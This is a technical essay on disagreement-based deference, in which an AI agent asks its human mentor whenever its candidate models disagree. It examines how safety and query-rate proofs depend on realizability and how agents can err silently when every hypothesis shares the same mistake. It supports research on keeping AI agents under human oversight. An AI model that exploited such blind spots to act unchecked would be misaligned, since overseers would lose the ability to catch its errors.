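# Realizability in disagreement-based deference: what the guarantees assume and what survives when no hypothesis matches the mentor

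## Asking the mentor when hypotheses disagree

In disagreement-based deference, a design for cautious AI agents, the agent acts on behalf of a person, its mentor, and keeps several candidate models of what she would do. It acts alone when the models agree and asks her when they differ. Theorists like the design because they can prove that, under stated conditions, the agent very rarely does anything on its own that the mentor would not have done, and needs her less and less as it learns. The proofs depend most on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the candidate models is exactly right about the mentor.

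### An agent that pays invoices

An agent might handle incoming invoices for the owner of a small firm. For each invoice, it can pay, hold, or ask the owner, who is the mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), a mentor has a fixed policy, not necessarily the best one, and when the agent asks, she shows it the action her policy picks for the case at hand. Other papers call her the demonstrator or the overseer.

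The agent starts with ten hypotheses, each a complete candidate account of how its mentor, the owner, answers. In each one, she pays any invoice below L euros and holds the rest, with L at 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. Together, the ten hypotheses form the class, which is everything the agent can consider. Suppose the owner has paid an invoice for 300 euros and held one for 800. Her answers rule out every limit up to 300 and every limit above 800. The five remaining hypotheses are the committee, the ones the agent still considers possible.

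Under the disagreement trigger, the agent acts if all the hypotheses agree on what the mentor would do and asks her if they differ. For an invoice of 250 euros, all five hypotheses predict that she would pay, so the agent pays. For an invoice of 600 euros, three predict that she would hold it and two that she would pay, so the agent asks. She pays, which rules out those three and leaves only the limits of 700 and 800 euros. From then on, the agent asks her only about invoices between those two amounts.

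Next, an invoice for 200 euros arrives from a long-standing supplier, with a new bank account number. The owner would hold it and phone the supplier, because she once lost money to a fraud that used a changed account number. But no hypothesis in the class depends on the account number. Both remaining hypotheses predict that she would pay, so the trigger doesn't fire and the agent pays the invoice.

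Every committee member made the same mistake on the same input, which is a shared error. Because the committee agreed, the agent took the wrong action without asking, which is a silent error. Both happened because of misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis in the class matches the mentor. If she really pays anything below 700 euros unless the account number has changed, then including that rule would have made the class realizable. The rule would have survived all her earlier answers, and the suspicious invoice would have split the committee.

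The version space is the committee of all hypotheses consistent with the answers so far. *Activized Learning* (2011) traces the standard algorithm for using it to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994, and defines the region of disagreement as the set of inputs on which at least two members differ. The word "committee" comes from *Query by committee*, in which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained several learners on the same data and asked the next question where the learners disagreed most. They wanted to ask fewer questions, and answers are most informative where the learners disagree. An agent that acts for a mentor also treats agreement as permission to act, which relies on agreement much more heavily.

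Striking out hypotheses after one wrong prediction works only if the mentor always answers the same case in the same way. If she doesn't, the agent can weight the hypotheses instead. A hypothesis's posterior weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to each of the mentor's answers, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. For example, if two hypotheses start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the mentor paying an invoice, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25 after she pays. The committee is then a top set, made up of the hypotheses with enough posterior weight, where a parameter α determines how much is enough. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) build their imitator on such a committee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

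### Safe, and rarely asking

A guarantee for such an agent has two parts. The safety part requires that when the agent acts without asking, it does what the mentor would do, or at least causes bad outcomes barely more often than she would. The query part requires that the agent eventually asks only rarely.

A guarantee has to limit both mistakes and queries, because either limit is easy to meet alone. An agent that asks about every invoice makes no mistakes of its own but saves the owner no work, and an agent that never asks stays within any limit on queries. Cohen and colleagues note that without a bound on how often their imitator asks, their other theorems would hold for one that always asked. To show an imitator meeting both limits, they simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste.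 Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Going by the frequencies in the set-up, only about 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, so the imitator asked on about 4% of those. The mentor was one of the half-million hypotheses in the class, so the simulation illustrates the guarantee under realizability but does not test that assumption.

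Asking is rare if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls towards zero. An agent that asks a hundred questions in its first ten thousand decisions and a thousand in its first million fits this pattern. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard for learners that may answer "I don't know". It limits the total number of such answers, and the whole run fails if a single prediction is inaccurate.

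Learning theorists also study the extreme case in which the learner must be certain of every prediction it makes. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with showing that, among all learners that meet this demand, the one that predicts exactly when the whole version space agrees abstains least. The disagreement trigger therefore causes no unnecessary abstentions, given the class, but the learner can still abstain very often. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) points out that when errors are zero by construction, the abstention rate is the only remaining measure of a learner's performance, and for some classes that rate never falls.

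Suppose the invoice agent's owner distrusts at most one of her 400 suppliers, and the class contains one hypothesis for each supplier she might distrust and one in which she trusts them all. The hypotheses disagree about the first invoice from each supplier, and her answer "pay" rules out only the hypothesis that she distrusts that supplier. If she trusts everyone, the agent has to ask 400 times. The star number of a class is the largest number of inputs that can form this pattern, in which there is a base hypothesis and, for each input, another hypothesis that differs from the base on that input and none of the others. Questions become rare for every source of cases only if the star number is finite. Their number then grows no faster than the star number times the logarithm of the number of decisions.

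Guaranteeing safety while asking the mentor less and less often therefore requires some further assumption about the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor could have any policy, any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor herself is certain to avoid catastrophe. This holds even though they already assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. In earlier Bayesian work, they note, the further assumption was that the prior contains the true model or an approximation to it.

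### Whether the committee is uncertain and whether it is wrong

The disagreement trigger registers how far the committee members lie from each other. The owner cares how far they lie from her. For squared error, a simple identity connects these distances. Let p be the probability that the mentor pays a given invoice, hᵢ the probability according to member i, and h̄ the average over the members. Then

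average of (hᵢ − p)² = (h̄ − p)² + average of (hᵢ − h̄)²

The left side is the committee's real error. The last term is the spread among the members, and the trigger measures only this term. The other term, (h̄ − p)², is the error the members share, and computing it requires knowing p. Suppose three members put the probability of payment at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and the true probability is 0.10. The spread is then about 0.0003, and the shared error is about 0.67.

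If two hypotheses on the committee make different predictions about the mentor, at least one of them is wrong, but all of them can agree and still be wrong. Realizability rules this out provided that the true hypothesis is also on the committee, because any unanimous prediction then includes the correct one.

How often a committee agrees depends on the hypothesis class as well as the evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with points on a plane. Each hypothesis is a rectangle that labels the points inside it positive. If the class contains only upright rectangles, all the hypotheses that fit the data agree on the labels of two of three new points. If it also contains tilted rectangles, the hypotheses that fit disagree about all three. The data are the same in both cases, so the earlier agreement came from restricting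 the class.

Even when the class contains the truth, the committee's disagreement may not reveal its ignorance, because the committee may be a poor sample of the class. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble, a committee of separately initialised neural networks, on a curve that oscillates quickly on its left side, where the data have almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting very irregular functions, made the ensemble miss the oscillations, yet the networks' disagreement stayed low there. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a starker case, in which the data leave two opposite answers equally likely in one region. Members drawn faithfully from the posterior would split between the two answers. The ensemble members in this case instead converge on one prediction as training goes on, so their disagreement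 falls to zero even though the data still do not favour either answer.

Shared errors are also common among large language models from different companies. These models aren't hypotheses about a mentor, but they show that separately trained models can still make strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so choosing more accurate members may not make a committee safer.

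*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. The same figures allow a rough estimate of how an agent would have done if it had acted only when all 15 models agreed and asked the mentor otherwise. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the agent could have erred without asking on at most 1.6% of them. It would have had to ask on at least 14.1%, the share on which the majority was wrong and some model was right. Requiring unanimity among many models protects against errors much better than a majority vote, but it depends on at least one model dissenting, so it gives no protection on a question that every model gets wrong in the same way.

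### Noise, too little data and a class without the mentor

Misspecification is easy to confuse with noise in the mentor's answers, which is a milder problem. Suppose the owner pays invoices of 650 euros nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. No hypothesis can predict each of her answers, but one that puts the probability of paying at 0.9 is exactly right about her, so the class can still be realizable. Cohen and colleagues allow mentors who act randomly in this way and still assume realizability. The main effect of noise is that the mentor has to answer more questions. By a bound that Li and colleagues use for a biased coin, 185 observations are enough to estimate such a probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, whereas a mentor who always gave the same answer would need to answer only once.

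After two answers, the invoice agent still had too little data to decide between five possible limits. More answers solve this problem, and the disagreement trigger suits it well because a lack of data tends to show up as disagreement. But no number of answers about amounts will produce a hypothesis about bank accounts.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the difference with three predictors: the best possible one, the best one in the learner's hypothesis class, and the one the learner has found. More data brings the learner's predictor closer to the best in the class, but the distance between the best in the class and the best possible changes only if the class changes. *DEUP* (2021) defines misspecification as the case where the best possible predictor is not in the learner's class.

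When a hypothesis class is too narrow, the resulting misfit can be mistaken for noise. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that a typical ensemble of straight lines fitted to a strongly curved relationship attributes the misfit to randomness in the data. An invoice agent could make the same mistake if its hypotheses allow for the mentor's moods. If the mentor tells it to hold one invoice with a new account number, the agent might attribute the answer to a bad mood rather than the new account number.

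The obvious remedy is a larger hypothesis class. *JUCAL* holds that the confusion with noise disappears once the models are expressive enough, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that for very flexible learners, such as neural networks, one can safely assume the best hypothesis in the class is about as good as the best possible one. They add that such learners have far more to learn, which for an agent with a mentor means asking more questions. Jiménez and colleagues object that limited data and regularisation still bias even flexible learners. A larger class helps, but the agent still has to search it and draw a fair committee from it.

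Few people expect realizability to hold exactly, so it matters how much the guarantees depend on it. *Embedded World-Models*, from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, lists among its open problems that the real world is not in the agent's hypothesis space. Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many contexts, though their own theorems rely on it. Where do the safety proofs use it, and would a hypothesis close to the mentor be enough? What happens to each half of the guarantee when all the hypotheses share an error, and is this the same failure as the overconfidence of a single Bayesian model? Could another assumption replace realizability, or could the agent at least detect that none of its hypotheses fit?

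An older approach also does without realizability. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) drops nearly all assumptions about the target and requires only that the learner do almost as well as the best function in a chosen class. Such a guarantee is called agnostic, and the function it compares the learner against is the best member. For the invoice agent, the best member might be a spending limit that is right about nearly every invoice but still lets the agent pay the fraudster. A guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as that limit may be of little use to its owner.

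## Where the safety proofs assume that one hypothesis is right

### Striking out hypotheses

If the mentor always answers the same case in the same way, the safety proof takes only a few lines, one of which needs realizability. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a game they call KWIK ("knows what it knows"), played between a learner and an environment. Both know the class H. The environment picks a target function h* from H, then presents inputs one at a time in whatever order makes learning hardest. For each input x, the learner either predicts the output to within a tolerance ε or answers "I don't know" and sees the correct output h*(x). It must keep the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit and the probability of any inaccurate prediction below δ. For an agent with a mentor, h* is the mentor's policy, and answering "I don't know" means asking her.

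Li and colleagues give an enumeration algorithm for a finite class and a noiseless mentor, which is the purest form of the disagreement trigger. Its committee is the version space V, which starts as all of H and loses every hypothesis that an answer contradicts.

The algorithm asks at most |H| − 1 questions. It asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each answer rules out at least one of them, and it stops asking once only one is left. The invoice agent has ten hypotheses, so it asks at most nine questions.

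The proof that its predictions are correct goes as follows:

1. At the start, V contains h*, because V is the whole of H and h* is in H.
2. A question never removes h*, because the mentor answers h*(x) and only hypotheses that predicted something else have to go.
3. So V always contains h*, and when all members of V agree on an output, that output is h*(x).

Line 1 is realizability. Without it, line 2 has no correct hypothesis to preserve, and line 3 shows only that the remaining hypotheses agree with each other. But the argument about the number of questions does not use h*. Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK requires the limit on questions to hold even if h* lies outside H, but does not require accurate predictions in that case.

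One of their examples shows how badly this can turn out. A bar has ten regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees who has come in and predicts whether there will be a fight. There are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 questions, while a learner that memorised the outcome for every possible group might need 1,024. Now suppose the bar actually has two instigators, Ann and Bob, and Carl can calm either of them. Ann comes in alone, the hypotheses disagree, so the learner asks, and there is a fight. That leaves the nine hypotheses in which Ann is the instigator. Next, Ann comes in with Carl, the hypotheses disagree again, so the learner asks, and there is no fight. The only hypothesis left has Ann as the instigator and Carl as the peacemaker. The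 learner will never ask another question, and it will miss every fight that Bob starts while Ann is away.

The enumeration algorithm can detect that the target is outside the class only if V becomes empty, which, as Li and colleagues point out, means that no hypothesis in the class is the target. This never happens when there are only two possible answers, because the learner asks only when members of V disagree, so at least one hypothesis matches whatever the mentor replies. With a third answer, V can become empty. For example, if the remaining hypotheses are split between paying an invoice and holding it, and the owner returns it to the sender, all of them are eliminated. The safe response would be to ask about everything from then on, but that would break the limit on questions, which must also hold for targets outside the class.

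When the hypothesis class is infinite, hypotheses can agree because they all share the same form. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent travels through a network in which each link has three features, and the cost of a link is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. The agent has used a link with features [1, 1, 1], which cost 3, and one with features [1, 0, 0], which cost 1. It can now predict that a link with features [0, 1, 1] will cost 2, without having used one, because every set of weights that fits the data gives 3 − 1. If links with both of the first two features actually carried a surcharge, the true cost would be lower than 2, but infinitely many sets of weights would still fit the data, and all of them would give 2.

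A designer who is unsure which class contains the mentor can combine several. Li and colleagues' union algorithm runs one learner for each of k classes. It requests the answer whenever a learner makes no prediction or two learners disagree, and it drops any learner whose prediction turns out to be wrong. They show that the number of requests is at most the sum of the separate learners' maximums, plus k − 1 to settle disagreements. The guarantee still requires at least one of the classes to contain the target.

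### Weighting hypotheses

If the mentor's answers are partly random, line 2 of the proof fails even when the class is realizable, because one surprising answer could eliminate the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues instead use posterior weights, under which the true hypothesis survives only with high probability.

The imitator works even when the mentor and the environment are random and depend on everything that has happened so far. Nothing ever resets, so the agent gets no practice rounds. The class of hypotheses can be infinite as long as its members can be numbered, and every hypothesis starts with some positive weight. Only the mentor's actions change the weights.

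At each step, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. The nth hypothesis belongs to the top set if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A smaller α therefore lets more hypotheses into the top set. The set never has more than 1/α members, because the nth hypothesis holds at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

The imitator then looks at each available action a and finds the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives to the mentor taking it. Call this i(a). The imitator takes action a on its own with probability i(a). Unless the members agree completely, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks with the probability that is left over:

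θ = 1 − (sum of i(a) over all actions)

Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.75 and gives a 0.9 probability that the owner pays an invoice, while another has a weight of 0.25 and gives a probability of 0.3. With α at 0.2, both are in the top set, and the imitator pays the invoice with probability 0.3, holds it with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.6. With α at 0.3, the second hypothesis drops out because its weight is less than 0.3 times the total. The imitator then pays with probability 0.9, holds with probability 0.1 and never asks. Hypotheses agree when they assign the same probabilities to the mentor's actions, so an imitator that has stopped asking still acts randomly, with the probabilities it predicts for the mentor.

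### Why the true hypothesis stays in the top set

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the one that matches the mentor exactly. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability that this hypothesis never leaves the top set:

P(the true hypothesis is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight, z = 1/(current weight). It starts at 1/w and rises when the true hypothesis loses weight. On steps where the imitator acts alone, no weights change, so z stays the same. On steps where the imitator asks, the mentor takes each action a with some probability m(a). Let ξ(a) be the average probability that the whole class gives to that action, with each hypothesis counted according to its weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the true hypothesis is then multiplied by m(a)/ξ(a), so z is multiplied by ξ(a)/m(a).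 Averaging over the actions the mentor might take gives

expected new z = sum of m(a) · z · ξ(a)/m(a) = z · (sum of ξ(a)) ≤ z

The last step holds because the probabilities ξ(a) add up to at most 1.

A supermartingale is a quantity that is never negative and that on average never rises from one step to the next. The probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, explain this bound as a bet. If the probability were any higher, an investor could buy a share in the quantity, sell only once it had risen c-fold, and expect a profit from a fair game. The true hypothesis's weight falls to α when z reaches 1/α, which is w/α times its starting value, so the probability that this ever happens is at most α/w. A hypothesis whose weight is above α is always in the top set, because the combined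 weight on the right-hand side of the membership rule is never more than 1. The true hypothesis therefore stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

Realizability lets the two copies of m(a) cancel. One is the mentor's actual probability of taking the action, and the other is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to it. They are equal only if some hypothesis in the class is exactly right.

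Suppose the two hypotheses about the invoice start with equal weights, so that z is 2 for each, and the one that puts the probability of paying at 0.9 is true. If the owner pays, its weight rises to 0.75 and its z falls to 1.33. If she holds, its weight falls to 0.125 and its z rises to 8. The expected value of its z after one answer is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as before. Now suppose she pays with probability 0.6, so that neither hypothesis is true. The expected value of z is then 4 for the hypothesis at 0.9 and about 2.9 for the one at 0.3. Both are above 2, so the argument doesn't protect either hypothesis. Whether a hypothesis that is nearly right could still get some protection is outside the scope of Cohen and colleagues' paper.

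### From membership to safety

While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set can't be higher than the true one:

i(a) ≤ m(a) for every action a

The imitator is therefore never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be. Cohen and colleagues call this inequality the crux of their strongest results. If the mentor would never pay an invoice with a changed account number, the true hypothesis puts the probability of paying at zero. That one hypothesis is enough to stop the imitator from paying on its own, however much weight the others have.

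The inequality also makes disagreement a measure of error. The mentor's probabilities add up to 1, and the imitator's unaided probabilities add up to 1 − θ. Since none of the imitator's probabilities exceeds the mentor's, they fall short of hers by exactly θ in total, so an imitator that seldom asks must be close to the mentor. Without the true hypothesis, θ can be small even when the imitator is far from the mentor. For example, if every member of the top set is sure that the owner would pay, but she would in fact hold, then i(pay) is 1, m(pay) is 0, and θ is 0.

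When the imitator asks, the mentor picks the action herself, which adds θ · m(a) to the probability of action a. Action a then occurs with probability at most (1 + θ) · m(a). These factors multiply over a long run, so the safety of the whole run depends on how quickly θ shrinks.

### The limit on questions also needs the true hypothesis

Theorem 1 limits how much the imitator asks over its entire lifetime. Writing |A| for the number of available actions,

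expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the imitator must ask more and more rarely, though it may never stop asking. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), which grows more slowly than t.

The enumeration algorithm's limit on questions came from counting eliminations, which doesn't work here because a question may shift the weights a little without eliminating any hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues instead show that the leading hypotheses can't go on making large errors. They first prove that the weighted average of the n heaviest hypotheses has an expected total squared error of at most 6/w + 3 over all time. If this average is accurate both with and without a particular hypothesis, and that hypothesis carries at least a share α of the weight,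 the hypothesis itself must be fairly accurate. At most 1/α hypotheses can carry that much weight, and together these steps produce the factor α⁻³. The cube of θ arises because the proof limits the squared disagreement on the occasions when the mentor acts, and these come up with probability θ, which contributes one more factor of θ.

The argument depends on an inequality early in the proof. Each hypothesis has a score, which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to everything observed so far. The scores of the n leading hypotheses add up to at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the same observations, because either the true hypothesis is among the leaders or every leader scores at least as high. If no hypothesis is true, this lower bound is unavailable, and the proof no longer limits how many questions the imitator asks. The enumeration algorithm keeps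 its limit under misspecification.

### How much the guarantees promise

Theorem 5 combines these results into a statement about bad events. It requires the mentor and the environment to be fair, meaning that neither reacts differently depending on whether the imitator or the mentor took an action. Let B be any event in the first t steps, and p the probability that it would happen if the mentor took every action. Write y for t²s/(27p). Then the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the top set is at most

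t²s / [ln y − 3 ln ln(1 + y^(1/3))]³

The bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. The full bound on the probability of B also includes α/w, to cover the chance that the true hypothesis drops out.

Cohen and colleagues want a guarantee that holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier theory of imitation learning assumed a limit on the possible loss. They object to this limit because people tolerate a one-in-ten chance of many bad outcomes but keep the chance of devastating ones below 1%. Very improbable events may therefore be arbitrarily bad, and if the mentor never lets something happen, she may have an arbitrarily good reason.

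The guarantees are less comforting when worked out for the invoice agent. Suppose the agent can pay or hold each invoice, its ten hypotheses have equal weights (so w is 0.1), and α is 0.01. Then s is 504 million. The true hypothesis stays in the top set with probability at least 90%, but the limit on the expected number of questions falls below the number of invoices only after 504 million invoices. Over 100 invoices, the bound in Theorem 5 drops below 1 only for events that the owner would cause with a probability below about e⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰.

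For short runs, the inequality i(a) ≤ m(a) directly gives a much better bound. Each step can at most double the probability of a course of events, so 100 steps multiply it by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Theorem 5 covers more probable events than this bound does only in runs longer than about 1.5 billion steps. Both bounds are strongest for events that the mentor would never cause, which can't happen while the true hypothesis is in the top set.

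The imitator did far better than its bounds in the travel-agent simulation, asking only about 487 times per run and losing no clients. Each hypothesis was a set of twelve probabilities, four for each of the three clients, for features such as a Michelin star or a wide choice of vegetarian dishes. Each probability was 1/3, 2/3 or 1, giving 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. Clients quit once another set explained the recommendations they received more than 100 times better than the right one. Cohen and colleagues set α at 10⁻¹⁴.

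If all hypotheses started with equal weights, Theorem 2 implies that the true one has at most about a five in a billion chance of ever leaving the top set. But Theorem 1's bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The small number of questions is therefore a finding about this particular class that Theorem 1 does not explain.

With such a small α, the imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. Under the leading hypothesis, the mentor had a 22% chance of recommending one combination of features to the second client. The imitator chose that combination on its own with a probability of only 11%, because the top set still included a hypothesis that put the chance at 11%, even though it had only about a four-millionth of the leading hypothesis's weight.

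### Having enough weight as well as being in the class

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses of their results, which are that they assume "a model class that includes the truth and a good choice of α". They add that a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

Theorem 2 gives no guarantee unless w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, is larger than α. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. But the designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so she has to guess w, and they can offer no general advice on how. Since the prior weights add up to 1, fewer than 1/α hypotheses can have a weight above α. In an infinite class, this excludes all but a finite number. The guarantee therefore applies only if the mentor matches one of the relatively few hypotheses with a prior weight above α.

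This limits what a very large class can achieve. Cohen and colleagues suggest a class of every program that computes a policy, with prior weights that halve for each extra bit of program length. They also mention a version with only fast programs, which keeps the imitator computable. Such a class may contain almost any mentor, but if the shortest program for her is 100 bits long, her prior weight w is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit in Theorem 1 grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, which here is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. Any realistic program for a human mentor would be far longer.

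The imitator can reduce this burden by starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, then using the resulting posterior as its prior. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true one. In the worst case, though, only one hypothesis disagrees with the mentor at each step, so each observation removes just that hypothesis and the weight of the true one hardly rises. The initial period can only raise the weight of hypotheses already in the class.

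### Agents that pursue rewards

An imitator can at best match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter had earlier designed an agent to earn more reward than its mentor while staying safe. The agent has one class of hypotheses about how the world works and another about how the mentor acts, and Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both, meaning that each class contains the truth. The agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined posterior weight reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models, so Cohen and Hutter call it pessimistic.

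To decide whether to defer, the pessimistic agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights. It calculates how much reward this mentor would earn in this world, and defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Over time, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and the agent earns at least about as much as the mentor.

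Its safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E within a certain limit of computational complexity, the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it first is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is now the prior weight of the true world-model and c is a constant that depends on E. The proof introduces a twin of the true world-model, which predicts exactly the same things until E happens and zero reward forever after. As long as E hasn't happened, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. The supermartingale argument keeps the true model's weight from falling too far, and the twin's weight with it. If β is close enough to 1, the twin remains among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan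 or defers.

The class must therefore contain the true world-model and a twin of it for each event that the agent should avoid. This proof doesn't require the class of mentor models to contain the mentor's true policy, although the results about reward and deferring do. The guarantee also differs from the imitator's, because it covers only events that have never happened before and doesn't keep the agent within the mentor's probability for each action. For example, if the mentor chooses between two options by flipping a fair coin, and one of them earns more, the pessimistic agent learns to choose that one more than half the time.

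In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design. Their agent maximises expected reward over one weighted mixture of world-models, which they assume includes the true one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. The agent doesn't check whether its hypotheses agree. Instead, a mentor takes over when the best total the agent can expect, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, falls to −1 or below, and stays in control until the outlook improves. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

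The true world-model's weight w matters less here than it does for the imitator. The expected number of times that the low-value trigger fires is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. This limit depends only on the logarithm of 1/w. A true model with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ contributes a factor of about 69, where the imitator's limit has a factor of at least 10¹²⁰. The guarantee that the agent will learn to do about as well as its best mentor also contains ln(1/w).

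The safety theorem doesn't contain w. It uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can generate. For every program that fits the history so far, this prior also includes a somewhat longer program that makes the same predictions until some simply described event happens, and then predicts a loss of L forever. If L is large enough relative to the event's complexity, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. The proof relies on these pessimistic variants and doesn't require any program in the mixture to be exactly right about the world. The limit on deferrals does require the truth to be in the mixture. The enumeration algorithm is the opposite, since it keeps its limit on questions when the truth is missing but loses its safety guarantee. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to future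 work to find an approximation that would keep the guarantee.

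## How close a hypothesis must come to the mentor

A program is unlikely to match a human mentor exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct hypothesis gives some of the protection that an exact match would. Cohen and colleagues leave this open, but they think it plausible that if the best approximation to the mentor in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either. Whether this holds depends on what counts as a good approximation.

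The assumption has at least five versions, which differ in strength. In the table, m(a) is the mentor's probability of taking action a, h(a) is the probability that one hypothesis in the class assigns to a, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. The last column concerns a mentor with a rule that seldom applies but has no exceptions, like the owner who never pays an invoice with a changed account number.

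| What is true of h | Safety | Rare questions | Absolute prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals m, with a prior weight well above α | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Equals m, with any prior weight | No | Yes | Can fail |
| Within a factor of 1 + ε of m | Weakens as the run gets longer | Only for minute ε | Holds while h is in the top set |
| Within ε of m | Only for events much likelier than ε | No proof | Can fail |
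| Never above m | While h is in the top set | No | Holds while h is in the top set |

Each of the first three assumptions implies the one below it. The last one stands apart, because h may lie far below m.

### An exact match with too little weight

Theorem 2 protects the true hypothesis only if its prior weight w is greater than α. Theorem 1, which limits the imitator's questions, has no such condition. If the true hypothesis is in the class but has too little weight, the imitator still asks rarely but may not be safe.

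Suppose there are two hypotheses about the owner. In the lax one, she pays every invoice below 700 euros, and the strict one adds an exception for changed account numbers. The strict one is exactly right but starts with a weight of 0.01, against 0.99 for the lax one. With α at 0.05, only the lax hypothesis is in the top set, so the imitator never asks and pays the fraudster. It would do the same if the owner had first handled a million ordinary invoices herself, because both hypotheses predict the same answer to each.

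With α at 0.005, both hypotheses are in the top set. The imitator asks about the first changed account number, the owner holds the invoice, and her answer eliminates the lax hypothesis.

### A match within a factor of 1 + ε

A hypothesis h matches the mentor m within a factor of 1 + ε when two inequalities hold. The upper one, h(a) ≤ (1 + ε) · m(a), matters for safety, and the lower one, h(a) ≥ m(a)/(1 + ε), keeps h in the top set. The bounds below are not in Cohen and colleagues' paper, but they follow from small changes to its proofs.

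If h is in the top set, the imitator's unaided probability i(a) is at most h(a), and so at most (1 + ε) · m(a). Asking adds θ · m(a), as before, so

total probability of a ≤ (1 + ε + θ) · m(a)

Unlike θ, the extra ε never shrinks. The factors multiply over time, so an imitator that has stopped asking could still make a course of events (1 + ε)ᵗ times more probable over t steps. At ε = 0.01, this factor is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. If the mentor would cause an event with a probability of one in a billion, the bound on the imitator's probability of causing it reaches 1 after about 2,080 steps.

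This compounding matters for events that build up over many decisions, but some disasters take only one action. If the mentor's probability of taking that action is at most q at every step, the imitator's chance of taking it within t steps is at most q times the sum of the factors, or about (1 + ε) · q · t once it has stopped asking. For such disasters, a match within 1% is nearly as good as an exact one, as long as h stays in the top set.

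To see how long it stays there, let z again be 1 divided by the current weight of h. In the proof of Theorem 2, two copies of m(a) cancelled. Now one of them is h(a), and the ratio m(a)/h(a) can be as large as 1 + ε. After a question,

expected new z = sum of m(a) · z · ξ(a)/h(a) ≤ (1 + ε) · z

where ξ(a) is still the weighted average prediction of the whole class. Dividing z by 1 + ε for each question asked so far gives a supermartingale, and the same betting argument then shows that

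P(h leaves the top set within n questions) ≤ α(1 + ε)ⁿ/w

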